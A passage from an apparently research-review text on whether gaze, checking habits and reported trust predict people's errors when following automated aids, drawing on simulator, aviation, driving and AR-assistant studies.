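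The most direct test would be to change how much people check and see whether errors fall, but attempts to do this have had mixed results. Students in Skitka's study followed about as many wrong directives when told to verify as when not told, but nobody recorded whether they verified more. Kupfer and colleagues increased checking by warning people that the system could make errors, but not by telling them that they were responsible for the decision. The warning also raised people's opinion of their own decisions, but it could have affected their choices by making them suspicious as well as by making them check.

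A researcher could separate these effects by changing how easily participants can see the source data, without telling them anything about the aid's reliability. The simulator would open the necessary readings automatically for a random half of the diagnoses, and participants would have to click to open them for the rest. Both conditions would include right and wrong diagnoses, and an eye tracker would record whether participants looked at the readings. If participants looked more often when the readings opened automatically, and rejected more wrong diagnoses but no more right ones, then having to open the readings themselves would have caused some of the errors. If they looked more often but followed just as many wrong diagnoses, getting them to look would not be enough to prevent the errors.

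## Errors made after looking at the right information

A person can look at a reading that contradicts an aid and still follow the aid. Manzey and colleagues used two experiments with the simulated life-support system to examine how often this happens.

### Complete checks that failed

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked through five 40-minute blocks of faults. Fourteen of them never had an aid. The other 42 diagnosed faults by hand in the first block, then had an aid for three blocks. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before misdiagnosing one. It had always been right in training, but the experimenters had warned the students to check every diagnosis.

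Eighteen of the 42 students (43 percent) followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the aid must have caused most of the errors.

Eleven of the 18 students who erred had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong. A rule that flags incomplete checking would have caught only the other seven, or 39 percent of the errors. With so few errors, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 20 to 61 percent.

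Such a rule would also flag students who skipped a reading but still rejected the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues do not say how many students did this, but they report that the share of necessary readings opened did not differ significantly between students who erred and those who did not. With groups of 18 and 24, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.9 or more, so it may have missed a moderate one.

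Part of the reason is that coverage hardly varied. While the aid was reliable, students opened an average of 93.5 percent of the necessary readings, and this share stayed stable over the three blocks. Over the same period they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, mostly because they had learned which ones they could safely skip. A researcher who counted both kinds of reading together might have mistaken this decline for growing complacency.

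The hardest faults could not be diagnosed from readings alone, because two faults could produce the same ones. Students had to adjust the system and see how it responded to tell them apart. In one group, the aid carried out the whole repair once students confirmed the diagnosis. Most of these students opened the necessary readings for the hardest faults but tended to skip the adjustments. Eye tracking alone would have made these checks look complete, but the click log also recorded adjustments and so showed that the checks were incomplete.

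### Whether people took in what they saw

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading they opened than students who accepted it, although the two groups had not differed on the earlier faults. Those who rejected it slowed down when the data contradicted the aid, and the others kept to their usual pace.

The published F value of 12.13 converts to a d of about 1.1 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 1.8), or an AUC of about 0.78 (0.62 to 0.89).

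Manzey and colleagues took the unchanged pace as a sign that these students had not registered the contradiction, since noticing a conflict and weighing it before siding with the aid should take extra time. They also thought the students were unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, because all were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. But a student who noticed the conflict and instantly deferred to the aid would have kept the same pace, so time alone cannot show whether the students noticed it.

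The second experiment tested awareness directly. It is the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues in which 11 of 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. When the simulation stopped, students had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers compared the answers with the click log and found three routes to the error:

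- Six students had not opened every necessary reading.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened all of them and reported the contradictory values correctly, but had followed the aid anyway. He could not clearly explain why.

Three of the four inattentive students said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. They would have seen a standard flow if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

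These answers are good evidence that people seldom notice a contradiction and knowingly side with the aid, at least in this task, but weaker evidence that the four students never took the readings in. Comparing them with the students who caught the error is unfair, because those students had something strange to remember. One of the four might have read the low flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis and then misremembered the flow as normal, much as the pilots "remembered" signs of an engine fire.

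A researcher could check this by stopping the simulation after a correct diagnosis and asking the same questions. The check would need a separate group of participants, because the questions would make people more alert to later faults. If people often cannot report ordinary readings they have just checked, poor recall after an error is not a sign of unusual inattention.

Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 errors (55 percent, 95 percent confidence interval about 38 to 72 percent) followed a complete check. The share was only about a fifth in the study by Bahner and colleagues in which most students erred, so it varies widely even on nearly the same task.

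### Pilots who fixated the wrong mode

Studies of monitoring offer more direct evidence of looking without noticing than these click logs do.

Manzey and colleagues cite as an early example a 1997 study by Duley and colleagues on how superimposing one display on another affects the monitoring of automation. Superimposed displays occupy the same place, so a person watching one has the other in view. If people still miss failures, where they are looking cannot fully explain why.

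Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the best-known study of this problem in 2007. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulator flight while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation from the start of the data analysis, lists the events the team staged between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Several involved the autopilot's mode, the setting that determines what it does, such as holding an altitude or following a planned descent. In some, the team made the display show a false mode to test whether the pilot would notice.

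In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman (2023) describe what happened when the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would keep it from starting its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was on in time. Nine of the other 16 fixated the wrong mode on the display and did nothing about it. A rule that flagged pilots who had not looked at the mode would therefore have caught at most seven of the 16 errors.

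The nine pilots may not have noticed the mode, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it would do. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. The researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes and concluded that gaps in it contributed to the problems. Misunderstanding a correctly read display is a fourth route to error, beyond the three that Manzey and colleagues identified, though it was less likely among the well-trained students they studied. Researchers therefore need to test knowledge separately before they attribute an error to inattention.

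Pilots can also miss changes that are highlighted. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a report by Boeing researchers that 30 to 40 percent of mode changes go undetected, even though a green box briefly appears around the new mode. This figure does not separate pilots who never looked at the box from any who looked but did not take it in.

### Drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers on a track. The car steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead, but the drivers had to supervise it and take over when necessary. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds away. For 76 of the drivers, the test car did not brake, so they had to act to avoid a collision.

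Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed. All 76 had received reminders when they looked away from the road for too long, and 60 had been told in training that the car would not detect some obstacles. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30, so holding the wheel did not appear to reduce crashes.

The object had also been briefly visible from a curve about 14 seconds earlier. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed it before the car ahead swerved, and another was unsure, although all 11 had looked toward it from the curve. Many drivers who crashed said they had expected their own car to deal with the object or had realized too late that it would not. Those drivers saw the hazard but misjudged what the automation would do, which is closer to discounting evidence than to overlooking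 it.

The claim that drivers had their eyes on the hazard rests on a coarse measure. The researchers watched video of each driver and classed every glance as on or off the path ahead. At 70 kilometers an hour, an object 14 seconds away is about 270 meters ahead, where a bag a meter wide would span only about a fifth of a degree. The video could therefore show that a driver was facing the bag but not that they had fixated on it. The evidence is stronger for the last three seconds, when the object was close and in full view.

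The researchers divided the 15 seconds before the conflict into three 5-second periods and checked whether each of the 60 drivers in the last experiment had looked away from the road in each period. Even this coarse measure partly distinguished the drivers who crashed from those who did not.

| Period | Drivers who crashed (16) | Drivers who did not (44) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 seconds before | 50 percent looked away | 25 percent looked away | 0.63 |
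| 5 to 10 seconds before | 56 percent | 18 percent | 0.69 |
| Last 5 seconds | 38 percent | 7 percent | 0.65 |

For a yes-or-no measure, the AUC can be calculated from the percentages as (1 + share of errors flagged − share of non-errors flagged) / 2. So although many drivers crashed while facing the hazard, looking away still helped somewhat to predict who would crash. With only 16 crashes, the AUCs are imprecise.

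*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) found that drivers who crashed in this kind of test also responded later. It used data from 76 drivers, the same number as above, so it is probably a second analysis of the same people and not independent confirmation.

The pattern of drivers' fixations may be more informative than whether they were facing the road. In an experiment with 75 drivers, Louw (2016) used fog on the screen and extra tasks to disengage some of them from the driving. Crash outcomes did not differ between the groups, but drivers who crashed in the first critical event had an erratic pattern of fixations, unlike those who did not crash. The erratic pattern may have been a response to the emergency.

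### Knowing without fixating

Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots also pick up useful information without looking directly at it. They notice movement especially well at the edge of vision, such as how fast the airspeed scale is changing or what the other pilot is doing. A pilot who notices something this way will often turn to look at it, but the eye tracker will not record what prompted the look.

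Any rule based on fixations can miss errors by people who looked at the decisive item without noticing what it showed, and can also flag people who took in the information without fixating it. Suppose that a rule flags everyone who never fixated the decisive item. If it catches 39 percent of errors, as in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, but also flags 20 percent of the people who avoided an error, its AUC would be only about 0.60.

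Mumaw and Billman list several reasons why people may look at something without paying attention to it. People cannot keep up close monitoring for long, and pilots sometimes let their minds wander while their eyes stay on a display. They may also be listening to a complicated radio message, or they may see what they expect to see. Mumaw and Billman give the example of the Spanair flight 5022 crash, in which the crew checked the wing flaps before takeoff and failed to see that they were not extended.

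Expectation is the most relevant of these causes for work with an aid, because a diagnosis leads the person to expect certain readings. The three students who reported a standard nitrogen flow fit this explanation. If it is right, people should make more errors after a complete check when they see the aid's answer before they look at the data. A researcher could test this by varying the order.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other evidence. They consider the right control action the best sign of awareness, because a pilot who takes it has probably seen and understood the problem. An evaluator can also briefly hide the display during a flight and ask the pilot for a current reading. This relies less on memory than questions asked at the end of the flight, but it interrupts the work and may encourage pilots to watch the displays more closely than usual.

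### How accurate a gaze measure can be

As with cancers that readers fixate but miss, coverage cannot single out errors made after complete looking. Even if everyone who avoided the error had looked at everything,

highest AUC = 1 − (share of errors made after complete looking) / 2

| Source | Errors | Made after looking at the decisive information | Highest AUC for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 | 11 | 0.69 |
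| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, wrong cruise mode | 16 | 9 | 0.72 |

A better eye tracker or a larger sample would not raise these limits, although a larger sample would make them less uncertain. Real AUCs will usually be lower, because some people who avoid the error will not have looked at everything. The limit depends on the task, and would be about 0.90 if only a fifth of errors were made after looking at everything. It also applies only to predictions based on how much a person looked at on the occasion of the error. How thoroughly they checked on earlier occasions could predict better, because a person who checks everything this time may have a habit of skipping things.

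Dwell time per item does not have the same limit, because it can differ between two people who have looked at everything. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, time per reading had an AUC of about 0.78, higher than the best that coverage could have achieved there. Combining the two measures might predict errors better than either alone. If coverage perfectly identified the 39 percent of errors that followed an incomplete check, and time per reading ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.78, the combined AUC would be about 0.87. This figure is optimistic because it again assumes that everyone who avoided the error had checked everything.

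That figure comes from clicks. An eye tracker could measure just the time spent looking at the contradictory reading. This should be more precise than an average over all the readings, most of which may have looked normal.

A short dwell time may reflect skill rather than carelessness. Mumaw and Billman cite research suggesting that skilled pilots need less time per fixation because they extract information more efficiently. A fixed threshold, such as half a second per reading, could therefore flag the best operators. It is better to compare each person's dwell times with their own usual pace, since the students who caught the wrong diagnosis were no slower than the others until the data contradicted the aid.

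That result also means that the longer dwell probably came from noticing the contradiction. Telling people to spend longer on each reading may therefore do little good, because they could look at a reading for five seconds while expecting it to be normal. Their pace during normal operation also could not have shown in advance who would err.

The problem is worse for a system that warns people during their work, because it has no information about when the aid is wrong, and people who accept a wrong diagnosis behave much like people given a correct one. In the first experiment, the 42 students with an aid made 756 decisions about correct diagnoses and 42 about the wrong one. If time per reading distinguishes the 18 errors from the 24 correct rejections with an AUC of 0.78, but cannot distinguish the errors from the 756 decisions about correct diagnoses, its AUC over all decisions is 0.51.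 A measure that works well in a test with a staged failure could therefore be almost useless as a live warning.

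## Differences between people in checking and in errors

People who generally look less at the source data may make more errors than others, even if no individual makes more errors when looking less than usual. Individuals may also make more errors when they look less than usual, even if people who generally look less make no more errors than others. It is even possible for looking less to go with more errors in one comparison and fewer in the other.

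### Habits and occasions

Suppose Anna and Ben each receive many wrong diagnoses from an aid. Half are easy to recognize as wrong and half are hard.

| Person | Cases | Time spent looking at the readings | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Easy | 2 seconds | 20 percent |
| Anna | Hard | 4 seconds | 30 percent |
| Ben | Easy | 6 seconds | 5 percent |
| Ben | Hard | 8 seconds | 15 percent |

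Ben looks for 7 seconds on average and follows 10 percent of the wrong diagnoses, while Anna looks for 3 seconds and follows 25 percent. Between the two people, the error rate falls by 3.75 percentage points per extra second. But each person's own error rate rises by 5 points per extra second, because they look longer at hard cases and still get more of them wrong. A single line fitted to all four rows would fall by 2 points per second, which is wrong for both comparisons.

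For these figures, a regression with separate terms for each person's mean looking time and the deviation from it gives

error rate (%) = 36.25 − 3.75 × mean + 5 × (time on this occasion − mean)

This equation reproduces every row of the table. In real data each outcome is either an error or not, so researchers would normally model the log odds of an error and give each person a separate baseline. They should also include the difficulty of the case. In this example difficulty and looking time rise together perfectly, so no model could show whether Anna would have made even more errors on the hard cases if she had looked for only 2 seconds.

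A test with a single failure can still address both links if the researchers also recorded gaze beforehand. Each person's mean looking time comes from earlier occasions when the aid was right, and the deviation is how much longer or shorter they looked during the failure. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis differed from the others in their deviation but not in their mean.

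In *What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making*, participants classified aircraft on a radar screen by threat level. Across almost 10,000 classifications, eye measures explained 77.9 percent of the variance in decision time but did not predict whether a classification was correct. They did, however, explain 45.9 percent of the variance in accuracy between individuals.

The 45.9 percent may be inflated, because an analysis of individuals has only one data point per person. With 30 people, a regression on six eye measures unrelated to accuracy would still explain about 21 percent of the variance on average. In addition, pupil dilation was the measure most informative about accuracy, while scan paths and fixation durations mainly reflected decision time. The result is therefore little evidence that accurate people had looked at more of the relevant information.

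The same ambiguity affects Bruder and Hasse's result, in which eye movements predicted 75.6 percent of failure detections. Suppose half of the participants detect 90 percent of failures and the other half 40 percent. A model that only identified each person's group could predict that the first group would detect every failure and the second would miss every failure. It would be right 75 percent of the time, but it would not help predict when a particular person was about to miss a failure.

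### Whether gaze identifies good monitors

In 2004, Thomas and Wickens used eye tracking to study why some pilots notice an unexpected event and others don't. The pilots flew with a synthetic vision system, a realistic computer-generated picture of the world outside. Later researchers cited the study as statistical support for the concern that pilots become absorbed in such displays and miss hazards that appear only through the window. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) describes simulator studies in which pilots missed more unexpected events when compelling 3-D displays drew their attention into the cockpit.

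When each pilot encounters only one hazard, researchers cannot tell by comparing scanning with detection whether the pilots who missed it habitually watched the display or happened to be looking at it at the time. If some pilots also had more absorbing displays than others, the displays could explain both their scanning and their misses.

The German Aerospace Center's tests of applicants for aviation jobs come closer to measuring a habit. Hasse and colleagues found correlations of 0.21 to 0.33 between looking at relevant areas and later skill at manual control. If an employer chose half the applicants by gaze alone, about 57 to 61 percent of those chosen would be better than average at manual control, compared with 50 percent if it chose at random. The applicants knew their results would not affect their selection. In a real selection test, they might learn to look at the right areas without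 understanding what they see there, which would weaken the link.

In *Towards a model of human monitoring performance*, Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff compared the same 90 applicants' gaze with their results on other tests. They used only the middle two of four increasingly difficult scenarios because the easiest and the hardest did not distinguish the applicants well. Existing tests of concentration and memory did not correlate consistently with manual control, so gaze may add something to the tests the center already uses.

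When to measure gaze during a task is less clear. Hasse and colleagues concluded that the initial orientation phase and the phases when the automation was acting were best for identifying good monitors. Hasse and Bruder (2015), in *Eye-Tracking measurements and their link to a normative model of monitoring behaviour*, favored orientation and the phases just before the automation acted, because applicants for air traffic controller training concentrated most on relevant areas then. But for selection, the size of the differences between applicants matters more than their average, and a phase in which everyone looks at the right place is a poor one for telling them apart.

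### Traits, experience and temporary states

Researchers have looked for traits that predict who will check less or make more errors. The table lists these two outcomes separately because a trait can be related to one but not the other.

| Characteristic | Link with looking or checking | Link with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency potential | Predicts imagined monitoring; no difference in recorded gaze | Found in some studies with an older scale |
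| Conscientiousness | More looking at relevant areas | Not tested directly |
| Concentration | More looking at relevant areas | Not tested directly; no consistent link with manual control |
| Memory capacity | Weak and not significant | Not tested directly; no consistent link with manual control |
| Expertise | More efficient attention | Experienced people still make both errors |
| Age | Not separated from expertise | Not separated from expertise |
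| Earlier failures | More checking of the function that failed | Fewer errors in some tasks |
| Sleep loss | More checking | Fewer commission errors; omission errors not tested |

Complacency potential is a general tendency to monitor automation less than one should. A questionnaire from 1993 measures it mostly through trust in particular technologies, such as cash machines. Merritt and colleagues note that in many studies, scores on this questionnaire correlated with task performance or error detection. In their sample of 475 online respondents, however, answers to items on the same subscale agreed poorly for three of the four subscales (internal consistency of 0.34 to 0.39).

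They wrote ten new items, which formed two scales. One measures willingness to use automation to reduce workload, and the other measures attitudes to monitoring, such as whether constant monitoring is a waste of time. Respondents also said how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. People with more complacent attitudes on the monitoring scale tended to say they would monitor less (a correlation of −0.38). Scores on the workload scale (−0.07) and the older questionnaire (−0.08) were almost uncorrelated with these answers.

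The −0.38 probably overstates how well the scale would predict gaze, because people answered both sets of questions in one sitting and the questions were similar. Even if the scale correlated with gaze at 0.38, and gaze with errors at 0.33, the scale would correlate with errors at only about 0.13, assuming it was related to errors only through gaze. Reliably detecting a correlation that small would take about 500 people.

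Bruder and colleagues used a German questionnaire to test whether complacency potential was related to recorded gaze. They compared the 30 applicants who looked most at the relevant areas with the 30 who looked least. The groups did not differ in their attitudes to technology, but those who looked most were more conscientious (d of about 0.9) and less tolerant of ambiguity (d of about 0.8). Comparing extreme groups exaggerates such differences, which correspond to correlations of about 0.38 and 0.34 across the whole sample. Both would remain significant after correcting for tests of the questionnaire's eight scales.

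The link between looking at relevant areas and controlling the traffic well was stronger among the less conscientious applicants. Conscientious people may look at the right areas out of diligence, whether or not they understand what they see. This pattern needs replication because the researchers found it with a stepwise regression, which selects the predictors that work best in one sample.

Among the ability tests, mental arithmetic correlated with gaze at 0.36 and 0.54 in the two scenarios, and a concentration test at 0.25 and 0.42. Two memory tests had nonsignificant correlations of 0.18 to 0.27. A correlation of 0.27 would have been significant with 90 people, so this analysis probably included only about 37 to 50 of them, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 45 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation would be about −0.03 to 0.52. The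 results therefore don't rule out a moderate link between memory and gaze, and they concern memory capacity in general rather than working memory specifically.

Bruder and Hasse (2019), in *Differences between experts and novices in the monitoring of automated systems*, compared 21 experienced pilots and air traffic controllers with 33 applicants and found that the experts allocated their attention more efficiently. With groups of this size, a difference is significant only if the observed effect size (d) is at least about 0.56. Experience may not be the cause of the experts' advantage, because they had already passed selection for their jobs and were presumably older than the applicants.

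Samples from a single group also provide little evidence about age differences. The 90 applicants were 17 to 26 years old, and the students in the sleep-loss experiment described below were 19 to 32. An employer with staff aged 25 to 65 could not use either group to judge whether older operators check more or make fewer errors.

Experts who scan efficiently can also miss problems. In the study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, many of the experienced pilots fixated the wrong autopilot mode without correcting it.

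### Earlier failures

An earlier wrong diagnosis predicted both checking and commission errors among the students tested by Reichenbach and colleagues.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues pooled results from 25 simulator studies of pilots. The pilots missed 48 percent of first unexpected events and 29 percent of later ones. For events visible through the window, such as another aircraft on the runway, the share they missed fell from 50 to 23 percent. For events on the instruments, it was 41 percent for both first and later events.

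If the fall is real, a surprise made pilots watch the outside world more closely but not their instruments. The researchers had no gaze data to confirm this, and many of the events were not failures of an aid. They also combined events from different studies, so the first and later events came partly from different pilots using different displays. They note that many studies of first events outside the window used a display that draws attention into the cockpit, which may have raised the 50 percent figure.

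### Sleep loss

In an AutoCAMS experiment, people checked more when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students each worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half of the students met this failure during the day and half at night.

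Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. The odds of an error were about 12 times as high during the day, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 1.2 to 111.

Students opened 97 percent of the necessary readings at night and 92 percent during the day. They also took longer to respond to a diagnosis at night, 22.7 seconds against 19.6. Tired people are slower, which could partly explain the extra time but not why they opened more readings. The researchers suggest that students knew they were impaired and made an extra effort to protect their performance on the main task. They were slower at night on a secondary task, clicking on an icon.

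Every student worked both by day and at night, so the experiment could measure how each student's checking changed. The error result compares different students, because each met only one failure. The experiment therefore shows that sleep loss changed both checking and errors, but it does not show that the students who increased their checking most were the ones protected from errors.

Checking also rose by only five percentage points, while errors fell from 44 to 6 percent. But an average checking rate of 92 percent can include a few people who skip many checks, and sleep loss may have changed mainly their behavior.

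These results do not show that tired operators are safe. An alarm announced every fault, so the experiment did not test whether tired people miss events that an aid fails to report. Someone who makes the effort to check a diagnosis after an alarm may still watch poorly between alarms. The students also had to stay alert for only four hours on one night.

Among the 16 students who encountered the failure during the day, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 75.5 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 94.9 percent for those who rejected it (d of about 1.2, confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 2.2). The comparison included the critical fault itself, so it does not measure only earlier habits. Bahner and colleagues found a larger difference on earlier faults, while the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage. These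 results suggest that habitual checking predicts commission errors in some versions of the task but not all.

### How stable a person's gaze score is

A gaze score can predict a person's future errors only if it reflects something lasting. Researchers can test this by measuring the same people in two comparable sessions and correlating the scores. If this correlation, called test-retest reliability, is low, the score mostly reflects the particular session. For a link between lasting habits and errors,

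observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose people's lasting checking habits correlate with their errors at 0.4, but gaze scores from two sessions correlate at only 0.5. The observed correlation between a single session's score and errors would then be 0.28, and a researcher would need about 96 people to detect it reliably instead of 47. Averaging four sessions would raise the reliability to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.36.

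The two analyses of the 90 applicants do not report how strongly gaze scores correlated between scenarios. The correlation of 0.54 between gaze in one scenario and mental arithmetic gives indirect evidence of how reliable the gaze scores were. A score's correlation with another measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's own reliability, so the reliability in that scenario should be at least 0.54², or 0.29. Since the arithmetic test was separate from the simulation, some of the gaze score probably reflected a lasting ability. But 0.54 was the highest of eight correlations, and with only 45 people, the minimum reliability could be as low as 0.09.

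The sleep-loss experiment had two sessions a week apart, but the researchers compared only the averages and did not report whether the same students checked most in both. When students open more than 90 percent of the necessary readings on average, skipping one or two can change a student's rank considerably, so reliability may be low even if students' habits are stable.

Checking scores can also change within a session. Students who later followed the wrong diagnosis during the day checked less and less over the blocks, while the others kept checking thoroughly. A score from the first block might have missed much of this difference. To predict errors after long use of an aid, researchers should measure checking after similarly long use.

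A test of stability also needs a reasonably large sample. If scores from two sessions correlate at 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.79 with 30 people and from 0.46 to 0.71 with 100. Both sessions should be at the same time of day and use equally difficult tasks, and the aid should not fail until both are over.

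## Does gaze add anything to reported trust and decision time?

An eye tracker costs money and often loses data, while a trust questionnaire takes a few minutes and a computer can log decision time for free. Gaze is therefore worth recording to predict errors only if it has incremental value, which means it improves a prediction based on trust and decision time. A correlation between gaze and errors does not show this, because people who look less may just be those who trust the aid more or answer faster.

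### Whether gaze only restates trust

Trust in an aid is an attitude, which is distinct from acting on the aid's advice. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition, in which a person trusts an aid if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

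Researchers often treat more looking as a sign of less trust, reasoning that people watch what they don't trust. In a 2025 review of 22 articles, Lee and Gutzwiller found this pattern in about half of them and no relationship between trust and looking in the other half.

One modest correlation and ordinary sample sizes could produce this split. If there were no real link, about one study in 40 would find a significant negative correlation by chance, so half of 22 is far too many to be explained by chance alone. The other half are weak evidence against a link, because if the true correlation were −0.30, a study of 43 people would have only an even chance of finding it significant.

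The kind of trust may also matter. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people monitored a system with an automated aid. It separated trust based on how well the aid performs, how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). People with more performance-based trust looked at the monitoring task less often. There was no significant link for the other two kinds, but that does not prove that the link differs between kinds of trust.

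In a task the same group has used, looking less had little to do with missing faults. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, describe how 40 students tracked a moving target with a joystick, answered radio messages and watched four gauges for faults. In each block, a red warning light came on for all 28 faults and for 12 false alarms, so someone who ignored the gauges until the light came on would have made no omission errors. The students also looked at the gauges less when the tracking was harder, so workload can change gaze too.

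Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people over three sessions with an aid that was 70 percent reliable. Performance-based trust rose over time, while people looked less at the monitoring task. These average trends don't show that the people whose trust rose most also cut back most on looking. If everyone's trust rose by half a point and everyone looked 10 percent less, the averages would show the same trends, but trust would not help predict who looked less. Practice with the gauges could also reduce looking.

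Higher trust can go with more looking or less, depending on which area of interest is measured. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* tested 34 people in a simulated car that drives itself but can ask the driver to take over. Those with higher trust looked more at the displays inside the car. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, used a questionnaire to split 48 drivers into high-trust and low-trust groups. The high-trust group paid more attention to visual tasks unrelated to driving. Both results are compatible with less looking at the road, but a researcher who counted only fixations on displays would have reported that trust increases visual attention.

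A weak link between trust and gaze leaves room for gaze to add information. Call gaze G, errors E and the measure already available X. The partial correlation, which is the link between gaze and errors among people with the same value of X, is

partial correlation = (r_GE − r_XE × r_GX) / √((1 − r_XE²) × (1 − r_GX²))

and the share of the variance in errors that both measures explain together is

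explained variance = (r_GE² + r_XE² − 2 × r_GE × r_XE × r_GX) / (1 − r_GX²)

Suppose that trust correlates with errors at 0.28 and with looking at −0.20, and that looking correlates with errors at −0.30. Trust alone explains 7.8 percent of the variance in errors, and trust and looking together explain 14.0 percent. With trust held constant, the correlation between looking and errors is −0.26, slightly weaker than the original −0.30.

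Now suppose instead that looking correlates with errors at only −0.056, the correlation it would have if it were related to errors only through trust (0.28 × −0.20). Adding gaze would then leave the explained variance at 7.8 percent, even though trust and gaze are as weakly related as before. A low correlation between trust and gaze is therefore no evidence that gaze adds anything. To find out whether it does, researchers also have to measure errors in the same people.

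### Trust, gaze and errors in the same people

Rejc's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (2026), did measure all three. Eighteen people wore an augmented-reality headset that tracked their eyes and showed two virtual panels beside a juice-mixing machine. One panel was a chat with a language-model assistant, and the other was a manual that was always correct. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave plausible but wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps. Nobody had told the participants to expect this.

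Eleven of the 18 participants followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. The group followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions they could have encountered (39 percent).

The number of wrong instructions followed correlated at 0.59 with reported trust in AI, but only at −0.10 with time spent looking at the manual and −0.13 with time spent looking at the chat. At face value, the questionnaire predicted these errors far better than the eye tracker, but the comparison is biased in the questionnaire's favor in two ways.

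The trust ratings in the analysis were collected after the task in which the assistant made errors. Before the task, the participants who went on to err rated their trust at 3.14 out of 5, and the others at 2.98. After it, the ratings were 2.92 and 2.17. About four-fifths of the later gap arose during the task, probably because those who caught the assistant's errors had learned that it was unreliable. This is only an interpretation, because the difference between the two groups' changes in trust was not significant (p = 0.13). But Foroughi and colleagues also found that trust fell among people who detected a failure.

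Second, the gaze measure was coarse because it covered the whole manual for the whole task, when only the instructions for three steps contradicted the assistant. Participants who erred spent longer on the manual on average than those who did not (333 seconds against 289), perhaps because they were struggling with the machine. Rejc also counted it as an error when someone checked the manual and followed the assistant anyway. With 18 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of −0.10 runs from about −0.54 to 0.39, so the true correlation could be fairly strong.

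People with higher trust looked less at the manual, with a correlation of −0.33 across all three tasks. The published p-value of 0.013 was calculated as if there were 54 independent observations, but these came from 18 people who each supplied three. With 18 independent observations, it would be about 0.18. In an earlier study of 18 other people, who used the same equipment with an accurate assistant, trust was not significantly linked to where they looked.

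Rejc used regressions to predict errors from trust but did not add gaze to them. The three correlations among errors, trust and gaze on the manual allow a rough estimate of how much gaze would have added. Trust alone explains 34.8 percent of the variance in errors, and trust and gaze together explain 35.8 percent. A gain of one percentage point is negligible, but the study had too few people and measured trust too late for this estimate to show whether gaze improves the prediction.

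The participants also filled in a second questionnaire, about trust in language models, which correlated with errors at only 0.17 and had low internal consistency. Gaze might therefore add little to one trust questionnaire and much more to another, even when the same people fill in both on the same day. Studies that aim to show gaze is useful should compare it with the best questionnaire available.

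Reported trust may also be better at predicting when people follow wrong advice than when they miss unflagged events. An experiment in Yamani (2025), *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, separated compliance, agreeing with an aid when it gives a signal, from reliance, agreeing with it when it is silent. For example, leaving a building when the smoke detector sounds is compliance, and staying because it is quiet is reliance. False alarms mainly reduced compliance, and misses mainly reduced reliance. Trust partly explained the effect of the aid's errors on compliance but did not explain their effect on reliance.

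Following a wrong signal is a commission error, and trusting the aid when it wrongly stays silent leads to an omission error. If the result holds, trust questionnaires explain less of the variation in omission errors than in commission errors, so gaze has more to add in predicting omissions. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured agreement with the aid in general. The role of trust also varies between tasks. Yamani reports that trust grew during the experiment only when the aid was perfect, but in the three-session study performance-based trust grew with an aid that was wrong 30 percent of the time.

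### Gaze against a test of awareness

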